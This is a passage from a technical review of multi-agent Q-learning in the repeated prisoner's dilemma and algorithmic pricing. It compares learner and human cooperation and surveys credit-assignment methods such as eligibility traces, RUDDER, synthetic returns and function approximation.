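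Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied such pairs with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Each learner's table has one entry for cooperating and one for defecting, and Boltzmann exploration turns the difference between them into a probability of cooperating. With α = 0.01 and a temperature of 1, which controls how randomly the learners choose, the pair has a single equilibrium, in which each cooperates about 23% of the time. The discount factor γ does not move this equilibrium, but it determines whether the learners settle there. They do when γ is below about 0.75, but above that they oscillate indefinitely unless their tables start out perfectly matched.

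One run at γ = 0.8 shows how the oscillation starts. The learners begin with cooperation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 and Q-table entries close to zero. Defecting earns more, so both cooperate less, and the second learner's cooperation probability falls nearly to zero. Against this partner, the first learner's correct values are 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and it comes to cooperate about 27% of the time. That raises the second learner's correct values to 9.1 and 10.4, and with those values it would cooperate about 22% of the time. But the second learner almost never cooperates, so it rarely updates its entry for cooperating, which stays far too low.

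Over tens of thousands of steps the neglected entry catches up, and the second learner starts to cooperate. Both of the first learner's correct values now rise. Its entry for defecting follows quickly because it defects most of the time, while its entry for cooperating lags, so its cooperation collapses. The second learner's correct values then drop. Its entry for defecting falls faster than its entry for cooperating, so it cooperates even more. The learners have swapped roles, and the process repeats.

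A larger γ makes this worse because the correct entries then shift more when the partner's behavior changes. If the partner's behavior improves by an amount worth 1 per round, both correct entries rise by 1 at γ = 0, by 5 at γ = 0.8 and by 20 at γ = 0.95. The correct difference between them may hardly change, but while only one entry has adjusted, the table shows a large false difference. A high γ makes reciprocal strategies stable in learners with a memory, but here it only magnifies the effect of the lag.

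The same lag can preserve cooperation. In another run at γ = 0.8, the learners started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They seemed to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million steps before falling into the oscillation. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, and if the entry for defecting has stopped at 3, for example, a learner defects only about once in 160,000 steps. Each defection raises the entry by just 0.14, so defection can take on the order of a million steps to become common. An observer who stopped the run earlier would have reported stable cooperation. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend examining every entry of the table as well as the behavior, since a slow drift in a rarely updated entry can reveal that the cooperation is temporary. These long cooperative phases did not appear when the tables started at high values.

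With ε-greedy exploration, identical memoryless learners can keep cooperating indefinitely because their Q-values for cooperating and defecting stay nearly equal. Geng and colleagues found this balance, which they call a pseudo-equilibrium and attribute to insufficient exploration and biased value estimates. For b = 5 and c = 1, the limit on exploration, 1 − √(c/b), is 0.55, and at ε = 0.1 the learners would cooperate in about 94% of their actions.

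*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) examines memoryless learners that explore their options sufficiently and then stop experimenting. Whether they learn to cooperate or defect depends on a formula relating the learning rate to the game's payoffs. The result also applies when the two learners follow different rules for experimenting. Cooperation is therefore possible even as exploration vanishes, but it depends partly on the learning rate, which would not matter to a player who knew the game.

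### Pricing algorithms

Economists study the same question in markets, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers. Calvano, Calzolari and co-authors reported in 2020 that Q-learning algorithms that repeatedly set prices often learned to keep them above the competitive level. When one algorithm undercut the other, prices fell and then gradually rose again, as if the undercutting had set off a temporary punishment. Timo Klein found similar behavior in 2021 with sellers that took turns setting prices.

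*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes these results and several later ones that complicate them. In one of the later results, Asker and co-authors found that prices above the competitive level appeared with the ordinary update, which changes one table entry after each round, but fell quickly to that level when the algorithms also updated the entries for prices they had not chosen. Banchio and Mantegazza traced some of this cooperation to coupling between the learners' estimates, which rise and fall together and periodically favor cooperation at the same time.

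The length of training is also a concern. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. If sellers changed prices once a minute, 100 million rounds would take 190 years. The slowest settings required this strict criterion, so many pairs probably settled much earlier. But even the 100,000 to one million steps in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations would take ten weeks to two years at that pace, and a real market would change in the meantime.

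Exploration also fades during training in these experiments, so random moves no longer disrupt the strategy the learners hold when it ends. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary applies to learners that never stop exploring. In one of the games that Kasberger and colleagues used (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12), the boundary lies above 1, so learners that keep exploring should spend most of their time defecting at any discount factor. Yet pairs at γ = 0.95 whose exploration faded after a long initial period cooperated slightly more than people did. Meylahn and Schäfer did not test their boundary at so high a γ, so the contrast only suggests that fading exploration matters.

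### Q-learners compared with people

The comparison with people comes from the same experiment. Kasberger and colleagues combined four discount factors with three rewards for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 or 48) and kept the other payoffs fixed. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for each of the twelve combinations and measured cooperation over 1,000 rounds after training. The human data came from earlier laboratory studies and from new sessions with 240 participants. In the laboratory, γ was the probability that the game continued another round.

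The table gives the human cooperation rate minus the Q-learners' rate, in percentage points, for learners with a memory of one round. The first number in each cell is for baseline exploration and the second is for fifty times as much.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32 | 8 / 8 | 19 / 19 | 27 / 36 | 14 / 44 |
| R = 40 | 21 / 21 | 59 / 60 | 41 / 60 | 27 / −2 |
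| R = 48 | 42 / 45 | 37 / 41 | 23 / 7 | 28 / −4 |

At the baseline, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve cases, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at γ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%. With more exploration, the algorithms cooperated more than people when both γ and R were high. A memory of two rounds increased their lead at γ = 0.95 to between 12 and 14 percentage points.

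More exploration did not help everywhere. At γ = 0.9 and R = 40, it cut the algorithms' cooperation from about 40% to 20%. At R = 32 and γ = 0.95, 92% of the heavily exploring learners always defected. Win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium in that game, although Kasberger and colleagues regard it as one and therefore find the result notable. A player who defects against it gains 18 immediately (50 instead of 32) and loses only 7 in the following round (25 instead of 32), so the strategy is unstable at every γ and abandoning it was correct. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in that game, but the algorithms almost never learned it when they trained with a single partner.

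Raising γ generally increased the algorithms' cooperation. The one exception was at R = 48, where the cooperation rate fell when γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95 because more of the algorithms learned to cooperate only after mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues call this strategy win-shift lose-shift. It is the intermediate strategy in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, and pairs that use it cooperate in every other round. At the baseline, it was the most common strategy for R = 48 at both discount factors. Learners keep using it when exploration ends before they have discovered how well they could do by exploiting each other. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the exploration rate at or above 5%, the strategy became less common but did not disappear.

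People used different strategies to cooperate than the algorithms did. In the four games with γ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together made up 83 to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The algorithms mostly learned win-stay lose-shift, win-shift lose-shift and tit-for-tat, partly because each trained with a single partner. When they changed partners within larger groups, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became their main cooperative strategy, but people still cooperated more.

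People also needed far less experience. They played at most about fifteen repeated games, whereas each algorithm started with no knowledge and trained over an enormous number of rounds. But the participants had a lifetime of practice in cooperating and could guess at a partner's intentions, so in effect they had already trained before the experiment. Both groups do respond to some of the same incentives. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) presents a measure, calculated from the discount factor and all four payoffs, that predicts when pairs of Q-learners will cooperate, and reports that it also helps predict human cooperation.

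### Whether the learners reciprocate

Researchers disagree about whether such cooperation deserves to be called reciprocity or, in markets, collusion. A high cooperation rate does not settle the matter, but the consequences of a defection can. Suppose a player in the donation game at γ = 0.9 defects once when its strategy says to cooperate, and then returns to the strategy:

| Partner | Effect on the defector's discounted payoff |
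|---|---|
| Plays win-stay lose-shift | −2.6 |
| Cooperates only after mutual defection | +1 |
| Has no memory | +1, until the partner's table changes |

Only the first partner gives a self-interested player a reason to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues make the same distinction. They regard cooperation as stronger and more strategic when retaliation sustains it and neither player can gain by deviating. They treat partial cooperation between memoryless learners as an artifact of the missing memory.

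The case for real reciprocity rests on learners that remember at least one round. Starting from tables that favor defection, they often reach win-stay lose-shift, and in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations they did so while continuing to explore. Such learners keep testing defection, and their tables correctly show that it loses more reward than it gains, even though nobody programmed them to punish it. The fall in prices after undercutting also fits this account.

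Sceptics can point out that the learners don't estimate how a partner will change in response to them. A pair reaches win-stay lose-shift through inflated starting values, sampling errors or both learners happening to explore at the same time. After that, each learner finds only that cooperating brings a higher return against its partner's current strategy. Many trained pairs also end with strategies that a partner could easily exploit. Their cooperation lasts because neither learner still explores, and it might not survive a new opponent.

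Evidence from real markets does not yet distinguish between these accounts. Assad and co-authors studied German petrol stations after pricing software spread there in 2017, and found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. This is consistent with algorithms learning to punish undercutting, but also with coupled estimates, since those too require more than one algorithm in the market.

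## Passing credit back faster

A Q-learner can take hundreds of rounds to learn that its partner has become willing to reciprocate. Part of that delay comes from the update rule, which uses one reward and moves value back one table entry per update. Several methods change how the learner passes reward information back, without changing the game or the partner.

### Targets that look further ahead

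An n-step return puts the next n rewards into the target and bootstraps only after them:

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(n−1) rₙ + γ^n max Q(sₙ, a′)

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the action and sₙ is the state n steps later. With n = 1 this is the ordinary target, and when n covers the rest of the episode it is the Monte Carlo sum. The learner must wait n steps before making the update.

Eligibility traces avoid the wait. The learner keeps a second table with a trace e(s, a) for each entry, all zero at the start of an episode. After each action it does four things:

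1. It computes the usual gap, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the entry it has just used.
3. It changes every entry of the Q-table by α × δ × that entry's trace.
4. It multiplies every trace by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

*On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026) describes the standard equivalence behind this rule. If the estimates stay fixed during the episode, the trace updates add up to the same total as updates toward a λ-return, which is an average of all n-step returns with weights (1 − λ)λ^(n−1). Setting λ = 0 gives one-step learning, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

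In the eleven-round chain, the trace of the cooperative act has been multiplied by γλ ten times by the round of the repayment. The act's Q-value therefore gains α(γλ)^10 of the repayment in the first episode, whereas with one-step learning it gains nothing from the repayment until the eleventh episode. With α = 0.1 and γ = λ = 0.9, the gain is 1.2% of the repayment, or 0.06, so the Q-value ends the first episode at −0.04 instead of −0.1.

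The coin model from the one-step analysis also describes the later episodes. One-step learning needed eleven heads because value had to cross ten links between entries, one at a time. With traces, value crosses each link without bootstrapping with probability λ, so the number of heads needed is one plus the number of those ten links at which the target bootstraps. At λ = 0.9, the average is two heads.

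| Update | Heads needed | Episodes to half of the repayment's value | Cooperative episodes until cooperating has the higher entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 11 | 107 | 113 |
| Five-step | 3 | 27 | 29 |
| Traces, λ = 0.9 | 2 on average | 16 | 13 |
| Traces, λ = 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

An ε-greedy learner that cooperates in one episode out of twenty would need about 250 episodes with λ = 0.9, compared with 2,300 for one-step learning.

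When λ is below 1, the first pass through the chain discounts the repayment by γλ per step instead of γ. A single cooperative episode is enough only if (γλ)^D b > c, which at λ = 0.9 holds for delays of up to seven steps. For longer delays, the learner still depends on bootstrapping. Setting λ = 1 removes this limit but brings back the full noise of Monte Carlo learning, so intermediate values often work best.

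### When cooperation is the exploratory action

The chain offers no choices between the gift and the repayment. In a repeated game, the learner acts in every round, and some of those actions are exploratory. Q-learning estimates what the learner would earn if it always took its best-rated action from the next step on, and rewards that follow an exploratory move are not evidence of those earnings. Watkins's Q(λ) therefore sets all earlier traces to zero whenever the learner takes an action that it does not rate highest.

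An exploratory gift keeps its own trace, which starts at 1 after the cut. The trace lasts until the repayment only if the learner takes no exploratory action in the next ten rounds, which has a probability of 60% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.3.

Cutting the trace does more damage when the partner responds only after several gifts in a row. As long as defection has the higher Q-value, each gift is an exploratory action and sets the traces of earlier gifts to zero. When the partner responds, the reward is credited only as far back as the latest exploratory gift, and earlier gifts get credit later through one-step bootstrapping. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that nothing later in the episode can restore a trace once it is zero.

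Sutton, Mahmood and colleagues (2014), in *A new Q(lambda) with interim forward view and Monte Carlo equivalence*, describe the same fault in more general terms. Methods in this family bootstrap at every exploratory action whatever λ is, so they do not approach Monte Carlo learning even at λ = 1. The paper's version of Q(λ) is equivalent to Monte Carlo learning at λ = 1.

An older alternative, from Peng and Williams in 1996, leaves the traces uncut, so all the gifts in a run share in the first payoff. However, this biases the table. According to *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016), if Peng's version converges, it settles on a blend of the best achievable value and the value the learner gets with its exploration included. This blend is correct only for a learner that never explores.

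How much this bias matters depends on how the partner responds to accidental defections. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and never explores, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. At λ = 1, where the bias is greatest, Peng's version would value cooperating after CC at 29 instead of 40, because the learner will eventually defect at random and end cooperation for good. Defecting would still be worth less than 5, so the learner would still correctly choose to cooperate.

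Experiments mostly favour not cutting the traces. On six Atari video games, *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) found that Watkins's cuts significantly hurt performance compared with Peng's version. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Peng’s Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, note that other studies also found that uncut methods performed better, despite their weaker theory. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that convergence is guaranteed if the learner's behaviour stays close to the policy it is evaluating. Learners that seldom explore come close to meeting that condition.

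### Expected traces

An ordinary trace credits only the actions the learner took in the current episode. Suppose a partner repays a gift made in round 0 or round 2, and either gift leads to the same state, "repayment due". If the learner gave in round 2 this time, the trace does not credit giving in round 0 for the repayment.

van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, replace the trace with its average over all past visits to the current state:

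z(s) = E[e | current state is s]

The learner still runs an ordinary trace and uses it to update a stored estimate of z for each state. A reward then changes every entry that has tended to precede the current state, including entries from earlier episodes that ended without a reward. If the state contains everything relevant to the future, the average update is the same as with ordinary traces, and its variance is equal or lower.

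In one test, a program moved at random through a grid whose exit gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. When the first reward came, in the seventh episode, one-step learning updated the value of one state. Ordinary traces updated the values of the states on that episode's path, and expected traces also updated states on the paths of the six unrewarded episodes. In another test, between 1 and 128 parallel routes led to the same final state. The error of ordinary traces grew quickly with the number of routes, while that of expected traces was much less affected.

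This sharing across episodes does not give an action credit for a payoff that comes in a later episode. The algorithm resets the running trace to zero at the start of each episode, so z(s) averages only over what came before s in the same episode. If a partner cooperates at the start of a new game because of a gift in the last round of the previous game, the opening state has no predecessors in any trace, so the gift gets no credit.

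### RUDDER: paying the reward out early

Traces send credit back from the reward to the action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' RUDDER algorithm instead moves the reward itself to the round of the action that earned it. It assumes γ = 1 and treats an episode's whole payoff as arriving at the end. It works in three steps.

First, a recurrent network, which reads the episode one step at a time and can store what it has read, learns to predict after every step what the episode's total reward will be. Second, the algorithm subtracts each prediction from the next. A large difference means that something in that step changed the expected outcome. Third, the learner immediately receives each difference as its reward for that step, in place of the original payoff. A correction at the end accounts for any remaining prediction error, so the episode's total reward stays the same.

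Take the earlier example in which nine coin tosses, worth 5 or nothing each, separate the gift from its repayment. A perfect predictor produces these figures:

| Event | Prediction afterwards | Reward paid at once |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates in round 0 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Learner defects in round 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Coin lands heads | 2.5 higher | +2.5 |
| Coin lands tails | 2.5 lower | −2.5 |
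| Expected repayment arrives | No change | 0 |

Cooperating now earns 4 more than defecting in the same round. Each toss's random effect on reward is credited to the round in which the toss happened, so it no longer affects the comparison as it did in Monte Carlo learning. The expected value of all later rewards is zero, so the learner only needs to average its immediate rewards.

If the state records that a repayment is due, the network can predict the total from the state in round 9 without using the gift that created the debt. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. They avoid it by giving the network only the changes from one step to the next, so it has to store the gift when it occurs.

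Their Theorem 1 states that the original task and the redistributed one have the same optimal policies. This holds however poor the predictor is, because every episode keeps its total reward. The theorem does not guarantee that a learner will find an optimal policy, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues say is difficult to prove. A learner that only averages immediate rewards needs a good predictor. If the predictor misses the gift and leaves the 5 in round 10, that learner's average for cooperating includes only the immediate loss. Running Q-learning on the redistributed rewards is safer, because its targets still include any reward left in later rounds.

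The guarantee applies to undiscounted totals. Suppose a gift reduces the learner's reward by 1 now and brings a reward of 5 twenty rounds later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.61 at the time of the gift, so giving is a mistake. After redistribution, the same gift yields a net reward of 4 immediately. RUDDER therefore makes the learner cooperate by ignoring the discount on the later reward. A designer who wants to keep the discount would have to train the network to predict discounted sums.

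On delayed-reward tasks the gains are large. The earlier comparison of Q-learning with Monte Carlo learning comes from a task called The Choice, in which the learner's first action selects one of two branches, chance decides the rest, and the whole payoff comes at the end. RUDDER needed far fewer episodes on average:

| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Watkins's Q(λ), λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
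| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

The time RUDDER takes to learn hardly depends on the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage over Q(λ) as exponential in the delay, but in this task it grows more slowly than that, from 19-fold to 45-fold to 100-fold. The comparison also somewhat favors RUDDER, because the Q(λ) learners explored with ε = 0.2 and cut their traces each time they explored, even though no action after the first had any effect. Peng's version of Q(λ) would probably have done better.

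Results on 52 Atari games are more mixed. RUDDER ran on top of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts a neural network's choices directly. It learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and slower in 20, and finished with higher scores in 29 and lower in 23. The improvement was clearest in four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that RUDDER's own network takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

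### Synthetic returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, link an earlier state directly to a later reward. Their program stores every state of the episode so far and learns to explain each reward as

r(t) ≈ b(s_t) + g(s_t) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(s_(t−1))].

The term b(s_t) is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone. Each c is the contribution of one past state, and g, between 0 and 1, sets how much those past contributions count now. Because c depends only on the earlier state, the program can evaluate it on entering that state, long before the reward arrives. The program adds this "synthetic return" to its ordinary reward and applies a standard learning method to the sum.

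Raposo and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment. The program made ten moves along a row of states and then received a reward of 1 if it had visited a particular state on the way. They set the discount factor for the final transition to zero, so bootstrapping could not carry credit back. The standard program therefore failed, while the one with synthetic returns solved the task.

Credit is harder to assign when unrelated rewards come between an action and its payoff. In Key-to-Door, a player can pick up a key, then spends 60 steps collecting apples worth 1 each, and then earns 5 at a door if it has the key. IMPALA, a standard deep-learning agent, learned to collect the apples but not to take the key consistently. With synthetic returns it learned to do both, and c rose sharply when it picked up the key.

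In the Atari game Skiing, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. IMPALA failed at the game on its own, but with synthetic returns it reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. The best run of Agent57, the previous record holder, had needed 43.5 billion. For this game, IMPALA with synthetic returns was trained only on the synthetic rewards, not the real ones. The figures come from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report that results varied substantially between runs and with the settings.

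The method assumes that past states affect the reward in a single later state. Skiing and Key-to-Door fit this assumption well. In a repeated donation game, every round gives a reward. If the partner responds to each move ten rounds later, each payoff depends on one particular past round. The formula adds up the contributions of all past rounds, so the method would have trouble identifying the round responsible.

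### Long delays in recent work

Researchers were still treating delayed reward as an open problem in 2026. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) used *Crafter*, a survival game in which players must gather materials before they can make tools, and moved all the rewards for technological achievements to the end of the episode. PPO with a recurrent network could not learn, but two methods that redistribute the reward could. One was the paper's own method, which bases the redistribution on explanations of the outcome. The two methods scored about the same at a horizon of 150, but at 1,000 the paper's method scored about twice as high.

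Much of the new work concerns language models that carry out long tasks and learn only whether they succeeded. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), giving every step the final reward reinforces useless steps in successful attempts and discourages useful steps in failed ones. The same error can occur when the payoff from cooperation comes late, because a gift is discouraged if the episode went badly for other reasons. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) tries to identify the few steps that caused the outcome and concentrates the credit on them. Other methods, described in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), use a language model to judge each step in hindsight or train a separate model to estimate progress toward the goal.

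Eligibility traces have returned to deep learning, where researchers had long believed they did not work. In November 2026, Elelimy and White reported trace methods that learn from each step as it happens and match or beat PPO in most of the environments tested. They also proved that if the learning rate changes over time, the learner must multiply it into the trace when it visits an entry, which applies to tables too. Applying the current rate to the whole trace later gives a different total and can change the values the learner settles on.

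Tabular learners get little attention in this literature. Pignatelli and colleagues leave methods designed for tables out of their survey because such methods do not scale to complex problems. For a small repeated game, uncut eligibility traces remain the simplest remedy. RUDDER shows that a network can redistribute the reward while the agent still chooses its actions from a table.

### Missing records, resets and learning partners

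All these methods shorten the chain of updates, but they differ in how they handle the other obstacles to late-paying cooperation.

| Method | State keeps no record of the act | γ too small for the delay | Payoff in a later episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-step returns | Works if n exceeds the delay | No help | No help |
| Uncut traces | Works if (γλ)^D b > c | No help | No help |
| Expected traces | No help | No help | No help |
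| RUDDER | Can work | Removes the discount | No help |
| Synthetic returns | Works only if the next state shows the act | Largely removes the discount | No help |

Against the partner who copies the learner's move from ten rounds earlier, a one-step learner with no memory always ranks cooperating below defecting. A trace records recent actions, so it can partly make up for what the state leaves out. If the learner's moves in different rounds are independent, then with uncut traces its value for cooperating minus its value for defecting is (γλ)^10 × 5 − 1. At γ = 0.9, this difference is −0.39 for λ = 0.9 and +0.74 for λ = 1, and it turns positive at about λ = 0.95. With Watkins's cuts and ε = 0.1, the difference is only 0.04 even at λ = 1.

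Expected traces lose this benefit. They average over everything that led to the current state, so if a gift and a defection lead to the same state, both get credit for the repayment. A result of van Hasselt and colleagues implies that a tabular learner using expected traces generally settles on the same values as a one-step learner. They suggest mixing expected and ordinary traces when the state is incomplete.

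RUDDER's network takes the whole sequence of moves as input, so it can assign reward to a gift that the learner's own state never recorded. This is enough against the copying partner, where the best policy is to cooperate every time, but not when the right move depends on a fact missing from the state, such as whether this partner has repaid before. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) covers a practical case of this kind, a program that sends people suggestions to exercise. Twelve decisions share one weekly outcome, and the burden of too many suggestions affects the following week's outcome. The paper's method redistributes the reward and also adds summaries of these delayed effects to the state.

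Experiments with synthetic returns show how a method can get around a low discount factor. In Catch, a game of catching falling balls, Raposo and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of a 20-ball episode. IMPALA caught all 20 balls with synthetic returns at γ = 0.9, but without them it averaged only 13 at its best setting, γ = 0.99.

None of these methods passes credit back across a reset without modification. The return stops at the reset, the traces go back to zero, RUDDER's network starts a new sequence, and the store of past states covers only one episode. A designer can join several episodes into one, but RUDDER's network has trouble with very long sequences.

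When the partner is also learning, passing credit back faster helps only once the partner responds to cooperation. If the partner has switched to tit-for-tat, eligibility traces at λ = 0.9 cut the number of exploratory cooperations the Q-learner needs to discover this from nine to three, and the wait from about 200 rounds to about 60 (at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1). This happens because the gift returned in the next round now raises the Q-value of the cooperation that earned it. A partner willing to cooperate first would therefore have to persist for less than a third as long.

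If the partner still defects in every state, passing credit back faster only shows the learner sooner that cooperating does not raise its return. RUDDER's predicted return would correctly fall by 1 at each gift.

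## Replacing the table with function approximation

Faster credit assignment does not shrink the table. If each state records both players' moves over ten rounds, the table has about two million entries, and a learner almost never visits most of them. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that computes Q(s, a) using far fewer adjustable numbers, called weights.

In the simplest version, the designer describes each state by a few features, x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on, and each action has its own weight for each feature:

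Q(s, a) = w₁(a) x₁(s) + w₂(a) x₂(s) + …

After each action the learner computes the usual gap δ between the target and the old estimate, and changes every weight of that action in proportion to its feature:

wᵢ(a) ← wᵢ(a) + α δ xᵢ(s)

A table is the special case of function approximation with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others, so each update changes a single estimate. If states share features, one update changes the estimates for all of them. A neural network extends this by learning its own features. Frick (2026) notes in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that changing even one parameter of such a model changes its estimates for all states and actions.

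### Two features in place of two million entries

In the earlier example, the partner copies the learner's move from ten rounds before, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the designer summarizes the last ten rounds by the partner's cooperation rate, p, and the number of gifts the partner has not yet had the chance to return, n. The features are 1, p and n/10, so each of the two actions has three weights, for six in total.

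Suppose all weights start at zero and α = 0.1. In a state with p = 0.6 and n = 4, the learner cooperates and receives 4. The weights for cooperating become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, which raises the estimate for this state to 0.61. The estimate for a state with p = 0.5 and n = 5, which the learner may never have visited, rises to 0.60. But the estimate also rises to 0.4 for a history in which nobody has cooperated, although the learner has no evidence about it.

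If the learner's moves are independent from round to round, one can work out where the weights settle. On average a tenth of the outstanding favours fall due in each round, so the learner values each one at v, where

v = 5/10 + 0.9 × (9/10) × v,

or 2.63. Cooperating adds one favour to the next state, so its estimated advantage over defecting is −1 + 0.9 × 2.63 = 1.37. The count therefore supplies the record that a memory-one table lacks. It also speeds up learning, because a repayment raises the same weight that sets the value of a new favour, and the value doesn't have to pass through ten separate entries.

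Other descriptions of the same history give different results. The last two columns show the estimated advantage of cooperating, first for this partner and then for one who copies the move from twenty rounds earlier, with the records lengthened to match:

| What the learner observes | Numbers to learn (delay 10) | Advantage, delay 10 | Advantage, delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint history | 2,097,152 | 0.74 | −0.39 |
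| Partner's cooperation rate only | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Cooperation rate and favours outstanding | 6 | 1.37 | 0.55 |
| Each of the learner's own past moves | 22 | 0.74 | −0.39 |

A learner that observes only its partner's cooperation rate has no record of its own moves, which help determine that rate. Its current move doesn't affect the rate until the partner responds, so cooperating and defecting lead to the same next state, and defecting stays ahead by 1 however long training lasts.

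The count of favours doesn't show when each one falls due. A new favour always falls due after the full delay, but the learner values it like the average favour in the count. At a delay of twenty rounds, this makes the learner cooperate when its own discount factor implies it should defect. The estimated advantage of cooperating stays positive for delays of up to 35 rounds, whereas the delay condition allows only fifteen.

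A separate feature for each of the learner's last ten moves removes the error, because the correct value is a weighted sum of these features. The weight is 5 for the oldest favour, which the partner is about to return, and 1.94 for the newest. However, learning again depends on a chain of updates, in which a repayment first raises the weight of the oldest move and one-step learning then passes the value to the weights of newer moves, one after another.

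### Networks that learn what to remember

These features work because the designer knows how the partner behaves. A recurrent network can learn a summary for itself. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it after each round from the latest observation o:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, o_t)

The network then computes its Q-values from h_t. Training adjusts the weights inside F, which determine what the hidden state keeps. RUDDER used a recurrent network to predict the total reward, whereas here the learner uses the hidden state to choose its actions. Against the ten-round copier, such a network could receive one round at a time as input, as a memory-one table does, and still keep a record of a gift in its hidden state until the copier returns it.

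A recurrent network has to learn what to remember, and the training method limits how far back it can learn to remember. In *Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks*, Harb and Precup (2017) trained a recurrent version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs one Q-value per action. Each training sample was a stretch of 32 consecutive steps, with the first ten used only to fill the hidden state. If a repayment comes more than 31 steps after the gift, the two never appear in the same stretch, so the network has little chance to learn that the gift is worth remembering.

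Harb and Precup's results on the Atari game Tennis resemble the problem of cooperation whose reward comes late. An ordinary DQN learned to keep returning the ball until time ran out but never learned to beat its opponent. They suspect that the reward for an attacking shot came too late and too rarely. The recurrent networks learned to win. With the better of two optimization methods, they came close to the best possible score after 19 rounds of training without eligibility traces and 13 with them. The player can see everything important in Tennis, so the recurrent networks' advantage probably came more from better credit assignment during training than from remembering hidden facts.

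### Deep Q-learners in the repeated dilemma

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* provides the closest comparison with the table. Besides giving a proof for tabular Q-learning, Bertrand and colleagues trained a DQN with 32 hidden units at γ = 0.8. The network first played several hundred iterations against a random partner, which taught it to always defect. It then played against itself while exploration decreased. In five runs, it reached win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

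Pretraining makes the network's estimates too high when self-play begins, because defecting against a random partner earns more than mutual defection does. The network reached cooperation by a different path from the table's. It began to cooperate after being exploited (CD) before it did so after DD or CC, and later stopped cooperating after CD. The experiment shows that a network can reach the table's result, but it does not test longer memory, because the network's only input was the last round, which has four possible outcomes. The experiment also still assumes self-play.

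Deep Q-learners with separate networks and changing partners cooperate less. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on graphs and matched each with randomly chosen neighbours. The payoffs had the same 5:1 ratio of benefit to cost, and γ was 0.99. On random graphs where each pair had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser graphs preserved more cooperation.

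Son and colleagues argue that having more neighbours acts like a lower discount factor, because the next partner is less likely to have the same strategy as the last one. They calculate that cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner loses its advantage when γ falls to 0.2, which is c/b. The input may also have contributed, because it included the partner's last move but not the learner's own, so the learner's next state did not directly record whether it had cooperated.

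In a second experiment, the learners chose their partners and saw 1, 5 or 10 of each candidate's past moves. Longer histories did not significantly change the final level of cooperation, but cooperation rose more slowly, peaking at around 100,000 rounds instead of within the first 50,000. Son and colleagues explain that a longer record helps exploiters distinguish unconditional cooperators from players who retaliate. When learners could also see who each partner was, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% and then fell below 30% if they saw one past move, but ended above 50% if they saw five or ten.

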